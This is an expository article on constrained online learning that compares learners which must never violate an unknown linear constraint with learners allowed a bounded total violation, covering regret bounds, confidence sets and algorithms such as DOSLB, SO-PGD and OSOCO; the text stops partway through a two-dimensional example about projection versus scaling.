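# The regret cost of never violating an unknown constraint, compared with allowing a bounded total violation

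## What is being compared, and how are regret and violation counted?

Constrained online learning is a branch of machine learning theory. It studies a learner, in practice a piece of software, that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and must keep some quantity below a limit while it improves. In the harder version of the problem, the learner does not know in advance how its actions affect that quantity and has to find out by acting and measuring. Choosing doses in a drug trial is an example, because the side effects of a dose can be discovered only through treatment. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) gives the example of a power network, where the effect of a control action depends on line parameters that the operator may not know. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett,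 2024) adds the example of a company that wants its app's notifications to engage customers without tiring them so much that they opt out.

A designer can require such a learner never to cross the limit, or can let it cross sometimes as long as the total excess stays small. The strict requirement tends to slow learning, because the actions that would reveal most about the limit are often ones that might break it. How much it slows learning depends on what is counted in two sums: regret, for lost performance, and violation, for broken constraints.

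### The protocol, round by round

Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, set the problem out in a form that carries over to most of its relatives. Play lasts T rounds, and each round t has three steps:

1. The learner chooses an action xₜ, a list of d numbers, from a set it knows.
2. It suffers a loss fₜ(xₜ).
3. It observes a noisy constraint value, yₜ = a·xₜ + noise, where the vector a is unknown.

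The learner knows the limit b. An action x is feasible when a·x ≤ b. The amount by which x exceeds the limit is g(x) = a·x − b, which is negative when a·x is below b. If there are several constraints, each has its own vector and limit, and a feasible action satisfies them all. The constraint stays the same throughout, while the measurement noise is drawn anew each time.

Hutchinson and colleagues let an adversary pick a new loss function every round, which the learner sees after acting. In "bandit" versions of the problem, the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. Other results concern Markov decision processes, where each round is an episode of several steps and the learner chooses a policy, a rule for acting in each state it may reach.

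Regret compares the learner with somebody who knew the constraint, and all the losses, from the beginning but had to stick to one action:

R(T) = Σₜ fₜ(xₜ) − min { Σₜ fₜ(x) : g(x) ≤ 0 }

A regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds means an average shortfall of 0.01 per round. The usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average shortfall goes to zero. When losses or rewards are noisy, researchers conventionally compute regret from their means. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári justify this in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* by arguing that the learner can't control the remaining noise.

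Consider an example adapted from *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022). The learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x, so its loss is −x. It must keep ax ≤ 1/4. It knows only that a is at most 1, so it can tell from the start that x = 1/4 is safe. The true value is a = 1/2, so the best feasible choice is x = 1/2.

A learner that always plays x = 1/4 never violates the constraint and has regret T/4. A learner that always plays x = 1 has regret −T/2. It does better than the benchmark because it violates the constraint, which the benchmark must obey. Low regret alone therefore doesn't show that a learner did well, and the second sum is needed to measure how much it violated the constraint.

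### Adding up the violations

Total violation is the sum of the excesses, with satisfied rounds counted as zero:

V(T) = Σₜ max{ g(xₜ), 0 }

Signed violation is the sum Σₜ g(xₜ). A round that satisfies the constraint with slack adds a negative term, which offsets violations in other rounds. With several constraints, it is common to compute the sum for each one and report the largest.

Signed violation can be zero even when total violation grows linearly with T. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, gives the example of a learner whose constraint values alternate between −1 and +1. For even T, the signed violation is 0, but the total violation is T/2 because every second round exceeds the limit by 1.

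The running example shows how this could mislead. Suppose the learner alternates between x = 0 and x = 1. The constraint values are then −1/4 and +1/4, which cancel. The earnings average 1/2 a round, exactly the benchmark, so the regret is zero. Yet the learner breaks the constraint in half of all rounds, each time by as much as the problem allows, and its total violation is T/8. Chen and colleagues prevent the same cancellation in the earnings by counting regret only in rounds where the learner falls short of the benchmark. On this sequence, regret counted this way is T/4.

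*Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) introduced long-term constraints to online convex optimisation. It used a signed sum because it required only that the constraint hold in the long run, and it related the setting to earlier work motivated by wireless communication. A signed sum makes sense for a resource that can move between rounds, such as a battery that is drained today and recharged tomorrow. However, the final total can be small even when a stretch in the middle was dangerous. As a compromise, Aggarwal proposes budget violation, the largest overspend over any run of consecutive rounds, which equals 1 on the alternating sequence.

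Signed sums can misrepresent safety because they let one patient's unusually mild dose cancel out another patient's overdose. Chen and colleagues describe a learner under a signed constraint as able to "earn" capacity for violation in one round and use it later. *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) had already avoided this cancellation by summing the squares of the positive excesses, which also penalises large breaches more heavily than small ones. The problem also arises outside contrived sequences. In simulations reported in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), a standard algorithm kept alternating between safe and unsafe episodes for as long as it ran, while its signed errors grew slowly enough that it appeared to succeed.

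A bound on total violation implies the same bound on signed violation, but the converse is false, so total violation is the stricter measure. It also suits a comparison with never violating the constraint, because V(T) = 0 exactly when every round satisfies the constraint.

Terminology varies between papers. Aggarwal uses "hard violation" to mean total violation. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) uses "hard constraints" for those that must hold in every round, and places total violation in the "soft" setting. Aggarwal also warns that CCV (cumulative constraint violation) means the signed total in some papers and the sum of positive parts in others.

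The measured violation also depends on the length of a round. In a Markov decision process, the constraint often applies to the expected cost of a whole episode, so a lower cost at one step can offset an excess at another, even when no cancellation is allowed between episodes. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by counting the violation at each step separately.

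### What the measurements say about the constraint

After some rounds the learner has a list of actions and noisy readings, and it needs an estimate of a together with an honest error bar. The standard estimate is regularised least squares: the vector that best fits the readings, with a small penalty, of strength λ, for being long. Define the matrix

Hₜ = λI + Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ

where the sum runs over the rounds played so far. The estimate is then âₜ = Hₜ⁻¹ Σₖ xₖyₖ. The matrix Hₜ records how much the learner has explored each direction. In the running example it is a single number, λ plus the sum of the squared actions. A round at x = 0 adds nothing to it, which is as it should be, since the reading in such a round is pure noise.

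The error bar is less straightforward than in an ordinary regression. The learner picks each action in the light of earlier readings, so the data points depend on one another, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier authors went wrong by overlooking this. Their own theorem allows for it. Suppose the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a has length at most M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action x and in all rounds at once:

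|a·x − âₜ·x| ≤ wₜ(x), where wₜ(x) = βₜ √(xᵀHₜ⁻¹x)

βₜ = σ √( 2 log( √(det Hₜ / det λI) / δ ) ) + √λ M

The confidence width wₜ(x) is the remaining uncertainty about the constraint value at x. The factor βₜ grows only slowly with the amount of data, and the square root shrinks as the learner gathers readings in the direction of x. The width is therefore small near actions the learner has tried often and large in directions it has rarely tried.

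In the running example, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, δ = 0.05, λ = 1 and M = 1, a learner that plays x = 1/4 every round needs about 35,000 rounds before the formula determines a to within 0.1. At x = 1/2 it would need only about 9,000, because each round contributes x² to the information, so doubling x quadruples the contribution. Choosing a cautious x reduces earnings here and also makes each measurement less informative.

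From the width come two sets of actions. The optimistic set contains every action that could be feasible given the data, and the pessimistic set contains only those that are certainly feasible, provided the error bars hold:

Optimistic set: âₜ·x − wₜ(x) ≤ b

Pessimistic set: âₜ·x + wₜ(x) ≤ b

An action belongs to the optimistic set if at least one plausible value of a would make it safe, and to the pessimistic set if every plausible value would. When the error bars contain the true value of a, the pessimistic set lies inside the true feasible set, which lies inside the optimistic set.

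Suppose the estimate of a in the running example is 1/2, with an error of at most 0.1, so a lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The optimistic set runs from 0 to 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, and the pessimistic set from 0 to 0.25/0.6 ≈ 0.417. The true boundary is at 0.5. An action at the optimistic edge exceeds the limit by 1/16, while one at the pessimistic edge earns 1/12 less than the best feasible action. Both edges approach 0.5 as the error shrinks. Algorithms that tolerate violation choose from the optimistic set, while the actions of those that don't must end up in the pessimistic set.

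### The safe start and its two margins

A learner that must satisfy the constraint from round one needs outside knowledge about which actions are safe, because it starts with no data. Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" in their setting. In practice, this might be the treatment a hospital already uses or the policy a company already runs. Sometimes the structure of the problem guarantees a safe action. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) studies doses whose side effects vanish at dose zero, so giving nothing is always a safe option.

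Being safe is not quite enough, because a learner also needs room to try something else. Two numbers measure that room, and Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, define both. Let cᵢ be the learner's guaranteed upper bound on the value of constraint i at the known safe action, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the vector and limit of that constraint. In the notation of single actions, the definitions become:

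s = minᵢ (bᵢ − cᵢ)

ρ = maxₓ minᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)

The starting margin s is the amount by which the known safe action is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints. The largest margin ρ is the greatest amount by which any available choice satisfies them all. Many papers call ρ the Slater margin. The learner knows s but not ρ, and s is at most ρ.

The definition of s uses the guaranteed margin, which can be smaller than the true margin. In the running example, x = 1/4 is safe and has a true margin of 1/8, but its guaranteed margin is zero because the learner cannot rule out a = 1, which would leave no margin. The action x = 0 has a margin of 1/4 whatever a is, and no other action does better, so s = ρ = 1/4 when x = 0 is the known safe action.

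In other problems, s may be much smaller than ρ, as Zuo and Stradi stress. For example, a hospital's standard treatment might be one point below a toxicity limit while some untried combination of drugs is ten points below it, giving s = 1 and ρ = 10. The same gap can arise when the standard treatment is in fact very mild but the hospital's records support only a loose bound on its side effects.

A learner that is allowed to violate the constraint can start without knowing a safe action. Bollini and colleagues study both settings and assume a known safe action only when the constraints must hold in every round.

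### What "with high probability" promises

Per-round feasibility almost always comes with a probability attached, in the form Chaudhary and Kalathil use:

P( g(xₜ) ≤ 0 for all t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability applies to the whole run. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 runs in 100 should have no violation in any round, which is a much stronger guarantee than 95 safe rounds in 100. In the remaining runs, the error bars have failed somewhere, and the guarantee does not limit how large the violations can be.

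The error bar widens fairly slowly as δ shrinks, because its width depends on δ only through a logarithm. In the calculation above, moving from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.0001 widens the error bar on the same data by about 30 per cent.

A weaker requirement is that the expected constraint value be within the limit in each round. Because the expectation averages over runs, a learner could exceed the limit in some runs, stay below it in others, and still comply. Hutchinson and colleagues give guarantees of both this type and the stronger one. Pacchiano and colleagues consider relaxed constraints of this kind useful because high-probability constraints often lead to overly conservative behaviour.

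The constraint itself also involves an average, because g describes the mean outcome and individual outcomes vary around it. At x = 1/2 in the running example, the mean is at the limit, so with symmetric noise half of the readings are above it. This is harmless if the noise comes from an imprecise instrument, but if it reflects real differences between patients, half of them have side effects beyond the threshold in a round that counts as safe. Chen and colleagues use the term "pseudo-constraints" for this reason, and argue from this that small excesses in the mean need not add much harm when the noise is already there.

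Dragazis and Pacchiano draw the opposite conclusion, at least for cases where a bolder action also has more variable effects. They require each realised cost to stay below the threshold with probability 1 − δ, and ensure this by adding a noise allowance to the estimated mean. At δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 2.4 times the noise scale. Because δ applies to each round, this setting permits up to 50 exceedances on average over 1,000 rounds. They treat δ separately from the probability that the estimate of the mean is wrong.

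When a learner randomises, the constraint can also be averaged over its random draws. Bollini and colleagues let the learner choose a lottery over actions and apply the constraint to the lottery's expected cost. With a threshold of 1/2, an even lottery between an action of cost 0 and an action of cost 1 is feasible in every round, although half of the draws have a cost of twice the threshold. Zuo and Stradi also mix policies at random and constrain the mixture's expected cost. In such work, "zero violation" means that the lottery's expected cost never exceeds the threshold.

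### The two guarantees

Both guarantees concern mean constraint values, and both come with a bound on the regret R(T) against the best fixed feasible action.

Under per-round feasibility, the learner starts from a known safe action with margin s. With probability at least 1 − δ, all T of its actions must satisfy g(xₜ) ≤ 0.

Under bounded total violation, the learner needs no safe action and may leave the feasible set in any round. Its total violation V(T) must stay below a bound that grows more slowly than T, and rounds that satisfy the constraint with slack do not offset violations in other rounds.

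## How does permitting about √T of violation lead to √T regret?

A learner that may violate the constraint a little can use optimistic play, which means treating every action in the optimistic set as permitted and choosing whichever looks best. This keeps regret low because the optimistic set contains the whole feasible set, so the learner can always choose the benchmark's action. It also limits violation, because an infeasible action stays in the set only while the learner is unsure whether it is feasible, and trying the action reduces that uncertainty.

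### The cost of a single round

Suppose the error bars hold and the learner plays an action xₜ from the optimistic set. By the definition of that set, the estimate âₜ·xₜ is at most b + wₜ(xₜ). The true value a·xₜ can be higher than the estimate, but by no more than another wₜ(xₜ). Therefore

a·xₜ − b ≤ 2wₜ(xₜ)

The violation in round t is at most eₜ = 2wₜ(xₜ), twice the confidence width at the chosen action. With several unknown constraints, the same bound holds for the largest violation, because the learner measures every constraint at the same actions.

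Regret has a matching bound. In a safe linear bandit, the learner earns a noisy reward with mean θ·x and has to estimate θ and the constraint. Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm called DOSLB (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Linear Bandit), which is optimistic about both. In each round, it pairs every action in the optimistic set with every plausible reward vector and plays the action from the pair with the highest predicted reward.

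The true θ and the best feasible action x* are one such pair, so the winning prediction is at least θ·x*. That prediction exceeds the true reward of xₜ by at most eₜ. The learner therefore earns at most eₜ less than the benchmark in round t.

Over the whole run, regret and total violation are each at most the sum of the eₜ, which is about d√T, as the next part shows. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) renames the algorithm DOSS and notes that this argument works for any convex set of actions. The argument requires no known safe action and no margin.

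### Adding up the widths

A learner cannot stay very unsure for long. The elliptical potential argument makes this precise by tracking the determinant of Hₜ, the matrix of past exploration. Assume that actions have length at most 1 and that λ is at least 1. Write uₜ = xₜᵀHₜ⁻¹xₜ, so that the confidence width is βₜ√uₜ. The version in Chen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Playing xₜ adds xₜxₜᵀ to the matrix, which multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + uₜ. To see why, rescale the coordinates so that Hₜ becomes the identity matrix. The new term then stretches one direction by a factor of 1 + uₜ and leaves the others alone.
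2. After T rounds, the determinant has grown from its starting value by the product of all the factors 1 + uₜ.
3. This growth has a ceiling. The determinant is the product of d eigenvalues, and their sum is at most λd + T because each action adds at most 1. For a given sum, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so the determinant can grow by a factor of at most (1 + T/(λd))ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives Σₜ log(1 + uₜ) ≤ d log(1 + T/(λd)).
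4. Each uₜ lies between 0 and 1, and in that range u ≤ 1.5 log(1 + u). Hence Σₜ uₜ ≤ 1.5 d log(1 + T/(λd)).
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Hence Σₜ √uₜ ≤ √(1.5 d T log(1 + T/(λd))).

Multiplying by 2βₜ, where βₜ never exceeds its final value of order √(d log T), gives a sum of order d√T log T. One factor of √d comes from the d directions to explore, and the other from the d unknown coefficients that the error bar has to cover. Researchers usually leave out the logarithm and write d√T.

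The simplest case shows how tight these steps are. With one dimension, λ = 1 and the action x = 1 in every round, uₜ is exactly 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds the uₜ add up to 9.8, while the bound in step 4 is 13.8. Their square roots add up to 199, while the bound in step 5 is 372. So the sum of the widths grows like √T, but the sum of their squares grows only like log T. DOSLB's stronger regret bound depends on this difference.

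### A small total spread over nearly every round

In the running example, the limit on ax is 1/4 and the true a is 1/2. Suppose the learner knows that its reward is x, its estimate of the constraint is exactly right in every round, and the width at the action it plays is 1/√t. It plays at the edge of the optimistic set, where the constraint value exceeds the limit by the full width. It therefore plays x = 1/2 + 2/√t, except in the first 16 rounds, when this formula gives 1 or more and it plays x = 1.

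| Round | Action | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The excesses add up to about 196 over 10,000 rounds, close to 2√T = 200. The average excess is only 0.02, against a limit of 0.25, but the learner violates the constraint in every round and is still 4 per cent over the limit in the last one. Its regret is about −392, because each unit of excess adds two units of earnings.

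As long as the error bars hold, the edge of the optimistic set is never inside the true boundary, even if the estimate is off. The excess in round t can therefore be anywhere between zero and 2/√t. The learner would stop violating the constraint only if its best action lay well inside the limit, because it would then have no reason to play at the edge.

The width of 1/√t is also optimistic. For noise of standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.05, the factor βₜ in the confidence formula is nearly 5 by round 10,000, so a learner using that formula could have a total several times larger.

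A different learner could play x = 1 in 784 rounds and the exact optimum x = 1/2 in the other 9,216. Its total violation would also be 196 and its regret would also be −392. If each round is a patient, the optimistic learner slightly overdoses every patient, while this one gives 784 patients the largest possible overdose and the rest the correct dose. Both learners satisfy the same bounds on total violation, so anyone who cares how many patients are dosed above the limit, or how far above it the largest dose is, needs a separate bound.

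### How DOSLB gets regret down to log²T

The d√T bound covers the worst case. When all the constraints are known and linear, optimistic algorithms can do much better over long runs. The feasible set is a polytope, a region with flat sides, and an optimistic learner always plays at one of its corners. There are finitely many corners, so every suboptimal corner is worse than the best by at least some fixed amount. The learner plays a suboptimal corner only while its uncertainty is at least that large, and the uncertainty soon falls below that amount.

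This argument fails when constraints are unknown, because the corners move whenever the estimates change and the learner may never play the same point twice. Chen and colleagues instead look at which constraints are active, meaning that they hold with equality. A corner in d dimensions is a point where d constraints are active. DOSLB always plays at a corner of some plausible version of the feasible set, so in every round it activates a group of d constraints, some known and some estimated. The number of such groups is finite, even though the corners can move continuously.

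A group is correct if all of its constraints are active at the best feasible action, and wrong otherwise. DOSLB can activate a wrong group only while eₜ is large. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional problem in which the learner maximises x₁ + 2x₂. The constraints x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0 are known, but the learner has to learn the constraint x₂ ≤ 1/2. The best action is (1, 1/2), with a reward of 2.

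One wrong group consists of x₂ = 1/2 and x₁ = x₂, which meet at (1/2, 1/2) and give a reward of 1.5. Uncertainty about the unknown constraint can shift this corner up the diagonal by at most eₜ, which raises the reward to at most 1.5 + 3eₜ. DOSLB never plays an action whose true reward is below 2 − eₜ, so it can play this corner only if 1.5 + 3eₜ ≥ 2 − eₜ, which requires eₜ to be at least 1/8. Another wrong group consists of x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = 1, which meet at (1, 1). That point exceeds the limit by 1/2, so it can be in the optimistic set only if eₜ is at least 1/2.

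Let Δ be the smallest such threshold over all wrong groups, which is 1/8 in this problem. The rest is counting:

- Each round with a wrong group adds at least Δ² to the sum of the eₜ². That sum is only about d² log²T, so there are at most about d² log²T/Δ² such rounds.
- The regret in such a round is at most eₜ. Since eₜ is at least Δ, this is at most eₜ²/Δ. Together these rounds add regret of at most about d² log²T/Δ.
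- In rounds with only correct groups, the action earns at least as much as the best feasible action. The learner is at the right corner but uses the plausible version of the constraints that allows the most reward, and this shift outwards at least makes up for any error in the estimates.

Rounds with correct groups therefore add no regret, but each can add a violation of up to eₜ, for a total of about d√T. DOSLB has log²T regret and √T total violation because nearly all of its remaining uncertainty leads to violation instead of lost reward. The regret bound holds even when regret counts only the rounds in which the learner earns less than the optimum.

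The result has conditions:

- The known constraints form a bounded polytope, there are finitely many unknown linear constraints, and the best feasible action is unique.
- The vectors of the constraints in each correct group are linearly independent, so that the group determines a single point.
- The noise does not concentrate in fewer than d dimensions. The learner can ensure this by adding a very small amount of noise to its own readings.

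Chen and colleagues suspect that only their method of proof needs the independence condition. The d√T bounds on regret and violation still hold without that condition.

The log²T bound is also useful only on well-separated problems, where every wrong corner either earns clearly less than the best action or is clearly unsafe. Every problem that meets the conditions has a positive Δ, but if Δ is tiny, d² log²T/Δ can exceed d√T. Even with Δ = 1/8 in the two-dimensional example, the leading term of the log²T bound is smaller than that of the √T bound only after roughly 90,000 rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, though, and in simulations of that example the regret was close to zero well before then.

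The same analysis confirms that violations are frequent. Chen and colleagues prove that, in every round where the error bars hold, DOSLB's action meets or exceeds the true limits of all the constraints in at least one of its active groups. If that group includes an unknown constraint, the learner almost certainly violates it, because it would meet the limit exactly only by coincidence.

If the learner has a finite list of actions, it violates the constraint in few rounds because it has no boundary to locate. Every unsafe action exceeds the limit by a fixed amount, and the learner rules it out once the width is smaller than that amount. Chen and colleagues show that a version of DOSLB for this setting plays unsafe actions in about log²T rounds, with a constant that depends on d and on how clearly the bad actions differ from the best one.

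DOSLB requires heavy computation because choosing the optimistic action is a nonconvex problem. A workable approximation solves (2d)^(U+1) convex problems per round, where d is the dimension and U is the number of unknown constraints, and adds a factor of √d to the general bounds. With ten dimensions and three unknown constraints, that is 160,000 problems per round. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* reduces the computation by adding random perturbations to the estimates and solving the resulting linear programs. Its method matches the regret and violation guarantees of earlier methods.

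### When an adversary chooses the losses

Optimism about reward works only if past rewards help predict future ones. If an adversary picks a new loss function every round, there is no fixed θ to estimate. The constraint is still fixed, though, so the learner can combine an optimistic set for the constraint with an ordinary algorithm for adversarial losses.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, do this for Markov decision processes with the algorithm SV-OPS (Sublinear Violation Optimistic Policy Search). They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of the probabilities that it visits each state and takes each action there. The expected loss and cost of an episode are linear in these probabilities, so the occupancy measure can replace x from the simpler problem.

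After each episode, SV-OPS estimates the losses. It sees only the losses along the path it took, so it scales up each one, more so when it was less likely to visit that state and action. It then shifts probability away from choices with high estimated losses. The resulting list of probabilities may break the constraints, so the algorithm replaces it with the closest list in the optimistic set. It builds that set using the lowest plausible cost of each action and allowing for uncertainty about how actions lead from one state to the next.

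The regret proof holds even though the optimistic set changes from episode to episode. The proof tracks the distance between the learner's list and the benchmark's. Under the measure of distance that SV-OPS uses, moving to the closest point of a convex set never takes the learner further from any point in that set. With high probability, every optimistic set contains the best feasible policy, so the correction never moves the learner away from it.

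The violation bound again follows from the widths, because the uncertainty about an action's cost shrinks like 1/√n after the learner has tried it n times. For episodes of L steps with X states and A actions, Stradi and colleagues prove that regret and total violation both grow like LX√(AT), up to logarithms. They assume only that a feasible policy exists, which the learner need not know and which may satisfy the constraints with no margin.

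In multi-armed bandits, where the learner picks one of K actions and there are no states, the regret can be smaller. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) present the COLB (Constrained OMD with Log-Barrier) algorithm in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*. It chooses a lottery over the actions from an optimistic set. They call this set a "safe decision space", although lotteries in it can violate the constraints.

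COLB's regret grows like √(KL\*), where L\* is the total loss of the best feasible lottery. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so L\* is at most T and the bound is never much worse than √(KT). If the best lottery loses only 0.01 per round, L\* is 100 after 10,000 rounds, and the bound is a tenth of the √(KT) bound. COLB achieves this by increasing an action's learning rate whenever the action's probability becomes very small, so that it can return to the action quickly if the losses change.

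COLB also keeps every probability at or above 1/T, and the optimistic set might contain no lottery that meets this requirement. Genalti and colleagues therefore relax each limit by K/T, which adds at most K to the total violation. The total violation still grows like √(KT) no matter how small the losses are, because low losses don't reduce the noise in the constraint measurements, even though they make it easier to compete with the best lottery.

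*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) uses a penalty instead of an optimistic set, for Markov decision processes with fixed rewards and a constraint on every step. Its algorithm, LSVI-AE, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward minus this penalty. The penalty is proportional to how far the action's lowest plausible cost exceeds the limit, so an action that might be safe has no penalty.

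The multiplier on the penalty rises with each observed violation and is at least t in episode t. By then, the learner can choose an action outside the optimistic set only if the action's estimated excess is at most about L/t, because the total reward in an episode of L steps is at most L. When costs are linear in d known features, Wei and colleagues prove regret of about √(d³L⁴T) and total violation of about L√(dT). They assume that every state has a safe action, but the learner need not know which. They argue that a learner with no known safe action should try risky-looking actions early, because what it learns makes most later episodes safer.

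## How can a learner stay inside an unknown feasible set, and how fast does it learn?

A learner that must never violate the constraint has to play actions from the pessimistic set, because those are safe under every plausible version of the constraint. This restriction causes regret because the best feasible action usually lies outside the set at first. The set grows towards that action only if the learner's safe actions provide information about that part of the constraint. Early algorithms ensured this with a separate exploration phase, which led to regret of order T^(2/3). Later algorithms explore and pursue reward at the same time, and achieve regret of order √T.

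### Exploring first

Chaudhary and Kalathil gave the first algorithm with a regret guarantee that never violates unknown linear constraints while an adversary chooses the losses. They call it SO-PGD (Safe Online Projected Gradient Descent). It works in three steps:

1. For T₀ rounds, it plays random actions near the known safe action x₀. Each one is (1 − γ)x₀ + γζ, where ζ is a random vector of length at most 1 that varies equally in all directions. The step size is γ = s/M, where M bounds the length of the constraint vector. The random part can raise the constraint value by at most γM = s, so it never uses up more than the starting margin.
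2. It estimates the constraint from these readings and builds the pessimistic set once.
3. In the remaining rounds, it runs projected gradient descent inside that set. After each round it takes a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. If the step leads out of the set, it moves to the closest point of the set.

The regret has three parts. Exploration costs at most a constant per round, so about T₀ in total. Gradient descent costs about √T compared with the best action in the pessimistic set. The last part arises because that set is too small. Random exploration adds information in every direction at a steady rate, so after T₀ rounds the confidence width is at most about 1/√T₀ everywhere. The pessimistic set then contains an action within about 1/√T₀ of the benchmark's action, and this distance costs the learner something in every remaining round. Ignoring constants,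 the regret is at most

T₀ + √T + T/√T₀

More exploration increases the first term and reduces the last. They balance when T₀ = T/√T₀, which gives T₀ = T^(2/3) and regret of order T^(2/3). Out of a million rounds, the learner would explore for 10,000.

This method performs poorly when the starting margin s is small. Because γ is proportional to s, the learner can explore only a small region, where noise hides the differences between actions. The last term of the bound grows like 1/s. The theorem also applies only when T is above a threshold that grows like 1/s⁶, so halving the margin multiplies the minimum number of rounds by 64.

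Chaudhary and Kalathil ran simulations with a square feasible set and a million rounds, and every sampled action was safe. Regret divided by t^(2/3) levelled off at about 20 for linear losses and 4 for quadratic ones, so regret grew at the rate in the theorem. They also drew the set that a learner would get by using its estimate without an error bar, and part of that set lay outside the true feasible set.

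*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) had already obtained the same rate for a fixed linear loss. In its problem, the constraint depends on the same unknown vector as the loss, and the learner observes only its losses. The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, also starts with random safe actions. It then plays whichever action in the pessimistic set has the lowest plausible loss, and updates the set every round.

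Safe-LUCB's regret falls to √T if the best action satisfies the constraint with some slack and the learner knows a lower bound on that slack. About log T rounds of exploration are then enough to bring the best action into the pessimistic set. Without this knowledge the bound is T^(2/3), and Amani and colleagues left open whether a better bound is possible. Chaudhary and Kalathil argue that the extra assumption makes little sense when losses change arbitrarily, since the best action can then be anywhere.

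Safe-LUCB keeps learning after its exploration phase, but it still needs that phase because ordinary optimism requires the best action to be among the options. If the pessimistic set excludes the best action, the learner may settle on another action that looks good, stop collecting information in the direction of the best one, and never enlarge the set there. In one of the simulations by Amani and colleagues, regret grew at a clearly worse rate without the exploration phase.

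### Choosing the direction optimistically

The solution is to use both sets. The optimistic set contains the best feasible action, so the learner can use it to choose a direction. The pessimistic set then determines how far the learner can safely go in that direction. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, call this directional optimism and use it in the ROFUL algorithm.

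ROFUL is an algorithm for safe linear bandits that takes zero as the known safe action. Each round, it finds the action in the optimistic set with the highest plausible reward, then shrinks it towards zero until it is certainly safe and plays the result. The set of available actions must contain the line segment from zero to each of its points, so that the shrunken action is always available.

This suits the problem because, with a linear reward and a positive optimum, the best action is as far from zero as the constraint and the available actions allow. So the learner has to find a direction and the distance to the boundary in that direction. ROFUL's regret is about (d/s)√T.

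The 2023 analysis also separates the regret from finding the best direction from the regret from finding how far to go in it. If every feasible action in a wrong direction earns at least Δ less than the best action, ROFUL chooses a wrong direction in at most about d² log²T/(s²Δ²) rounds. A learner that knows Δ can run ROFUL until it has chosen one direction often enough, then keep to that direction. Its regret is then about d²/Δ + √T, where the √T term no longer depends on d. That term remains because the learner must still approach the boundary from inside, losing some reward in every round as it does. DOSLB, the doubly optimistic algorithm that may violate the constraint, has only log²T regret on well-separated problems because it approaches the boundary from outside.

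### OSOCO, step by step

Hutchinson and colleagues extended directional optimism to adversarial losses with OSOCO (Optimistically Safe Online Convex Optimisation), under the same assumptions as SO-PGD. They shift the coordinates so that the known safe action is zero, which requires knowing its constraint value. The constraint value at zero is then zero, so the starting margin s equals the limit b, or the smallest limit if there are several constraints.

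The algorithm divides the run into phases:

1. At the start of a phase, it estimates the constraint from all the data so far and builds the optimistic and pessimistic sets. Both stay fixed until the phase ends.
2. In each round, an ordinary online learning algorithm proposes a candidate action x̃ₜ from the optimistic set. This inner algorithm ignores safety.
3. OSOCO finds the largest γₜ between 0 and 1 for which γₜx̃ₜ is in the pessimistic set, and plays xₜ = γₜx̃ₜ.
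4. It observes the loss function and a noisy constraint value at xₜ. It passes the loss function to the inner algorithm, which updates its proposals as if it had played x̃ₜ itself.
5. When the determinant of the exploration matrix Hₜ has doubled since the phase began, the phase ends and the inner algorithm restarts with new sets.

The learner works in phases because the inner algorithm's regret guarantee assumes a fixed set of actions. Restarting too often would add too much regret, but the determinant can double only a limited number of times, so there are at most about 4d log T phases. Restarts therefore increase the inner algorithm's regret by a factor of only about √(d log T).

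The learner explores without setting rounds aside for it. If it is unsure whether a region with low past losses is safe, the optimistic set includes that region and the inner algorithm moves towards it. The scaled-down action then gives a measurement in the same direction. Later optimistic sets exclude the region if it turns out to be unsafe, and later pessimistic sets extend further into it if it is safe.

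### Why OSOCO scales instead of projecting

SO-PGD returns to its safe set by projection, which means moving to the closest point in the set. OSOCO could also project its candidates, but Hutchinson and colleagues chose scaling because it keeps the learner in the direction the candidate was meant to explore. A small example shows how projection can go wrong.

Suppose an action has two coordinates, x₁ between 0 and 3/4 and x₂ between 0 and 1/2. The reward is x₁ + x₂ and the constraint is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 1/4. The learner knows that a₁ = 1, but knows only that a₂ is between −1 and 1. The true value of a₂ is −1, so the corner (3/4, 1/2) is feasible and has a reward of 1.25.

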